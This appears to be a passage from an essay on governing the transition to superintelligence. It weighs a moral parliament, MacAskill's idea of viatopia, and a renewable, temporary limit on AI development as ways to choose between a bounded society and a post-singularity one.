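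Bostrom and Ord have suggested using a moral parliament instead, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In our example, 45 delegates represent present people, 45 represent self-government and 10 represent the total view. Waiting beats launching now by 90 votes to 10, and it beats never launching by 55 to 45. The delegates can also bargain. As Arbital explains, delegates who care intensely about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it. The ten delegates for the total view might therefore give up nearly everything else in return for a guarantee that the limit will end.

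The parliament's decisions depend heavily on what happens if its delegates fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in Bostrom's original version, where the fallback is a lottery that makes one delegate dictator. Suppose 99% of delegates would create a heaven worth 1, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. The lottery's expected value is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the majority would concede almost anything to avoid it. The parliament could instead leave things as they are whenever bargaining fails. But a parliament in the bounded society would then favour the limit from the start, which brings back the status quo bias in another form.

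The result also depends on our credences. If more than half the delegates represented self-government, never launching would win a simple vote. But those delegates would lose only ten points by waiting, so they might well trade. Waiting does well in this example because it isn't the worst option under any of the views.

The total view favours launching now only because waiting might make the limit permanent. If the chance of that were below about 22%, waiting would lead to a successful launch more than 70% of the time, and the total view would favour waiting too. Both methods would then favour the bounded society for now. People who want to wait therefore have a strong reason to make sure that waiting is temporary.

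### Keeping both futures open

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then enter a long reflection, a period in which people work out what sort of future would be best before doing anything they can't undo.

MacAskill, who promoted that idea with Ord, has since developed a more general one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

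MacAskill suggests aiming for things that would be useful whatever people later decide, such as abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help people choose well, including time to reflect and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, although most past utopias look terrible to later generations. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them no way to decide between curing disease sooner and making superintelligence safer.

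The bounded society could meet most of these conditions only if its limit were temporary, because a permanent limit would rule out one of the main futures its people were supposed to consider. The post-singularity society might also qualify if power were widely shared and nobody had fixed its values in advance. But its people couldn't return to a world without superintelligence, whereas people in the bounded society could still choose either future.

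MacAskill doesn't equate viatopia with a ban. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he opposed stopping the training of new models now, because less careful developers would catch up and unused chips would accumulate. He favoured slowing down once AI could do much of the research that improves AI. He also described "lock-out", a firm decision to postpone another decision. His example was forbidding the settlement of other stars before 2100. A temporary limit on intelligence would be another.

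His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out a tension in such plans, which need a process that is hard to overturn but an outcome that stays open. A government strong enough to enforce the limit for a century might also be strong enough to keep it afterwards. Wiblin also wondered whether viatopia was vacuous, since it amounts to reaching a good position from which to reach a good future. MacAskill agreed that it was mostly a framework, but argued that it rules out some things, such as handing the world to an AI programmed with one moral theory.

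More time would not necessarily make people wiser. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous, because if humanity has been lucky in its moral progress, another thousand years of change could undo the abolition of slavery or the rise of democracy. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't a random walk, because people's beliefs also respond to what is right. His reply is reassuring only if the bounded society protects free argument, and strict control of research would make that harder.

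The most serious objection to reflecting first is that people would die during a long reflection, losing centuries of possible life before anyone had settled whether those centuries would be good for them. If superintelligence came first and was friendly, it could save these people, and they could take part in the reflection for as long as it lasted. But people would then have already made the decision they most needed to reflect on, whereas reflecting first keeps that choice open.

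The bounded society could reduce this loss by putting far more effort into slowing ageing, and it could make the limit expire unless people voted to renew it. Suppose they vote every 25 years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the limit lasts 125 years on average. If the limit continues until a vote repeals it, and each vote has a 5% chance of doing so, it lasts 500 years on average. Because people tend to favour whatever is already in place, the default could matter as much as the arguments. An expiry date would not compensate anyone who died waiting, but a person with 110 years left could vote on the limit at least four times.
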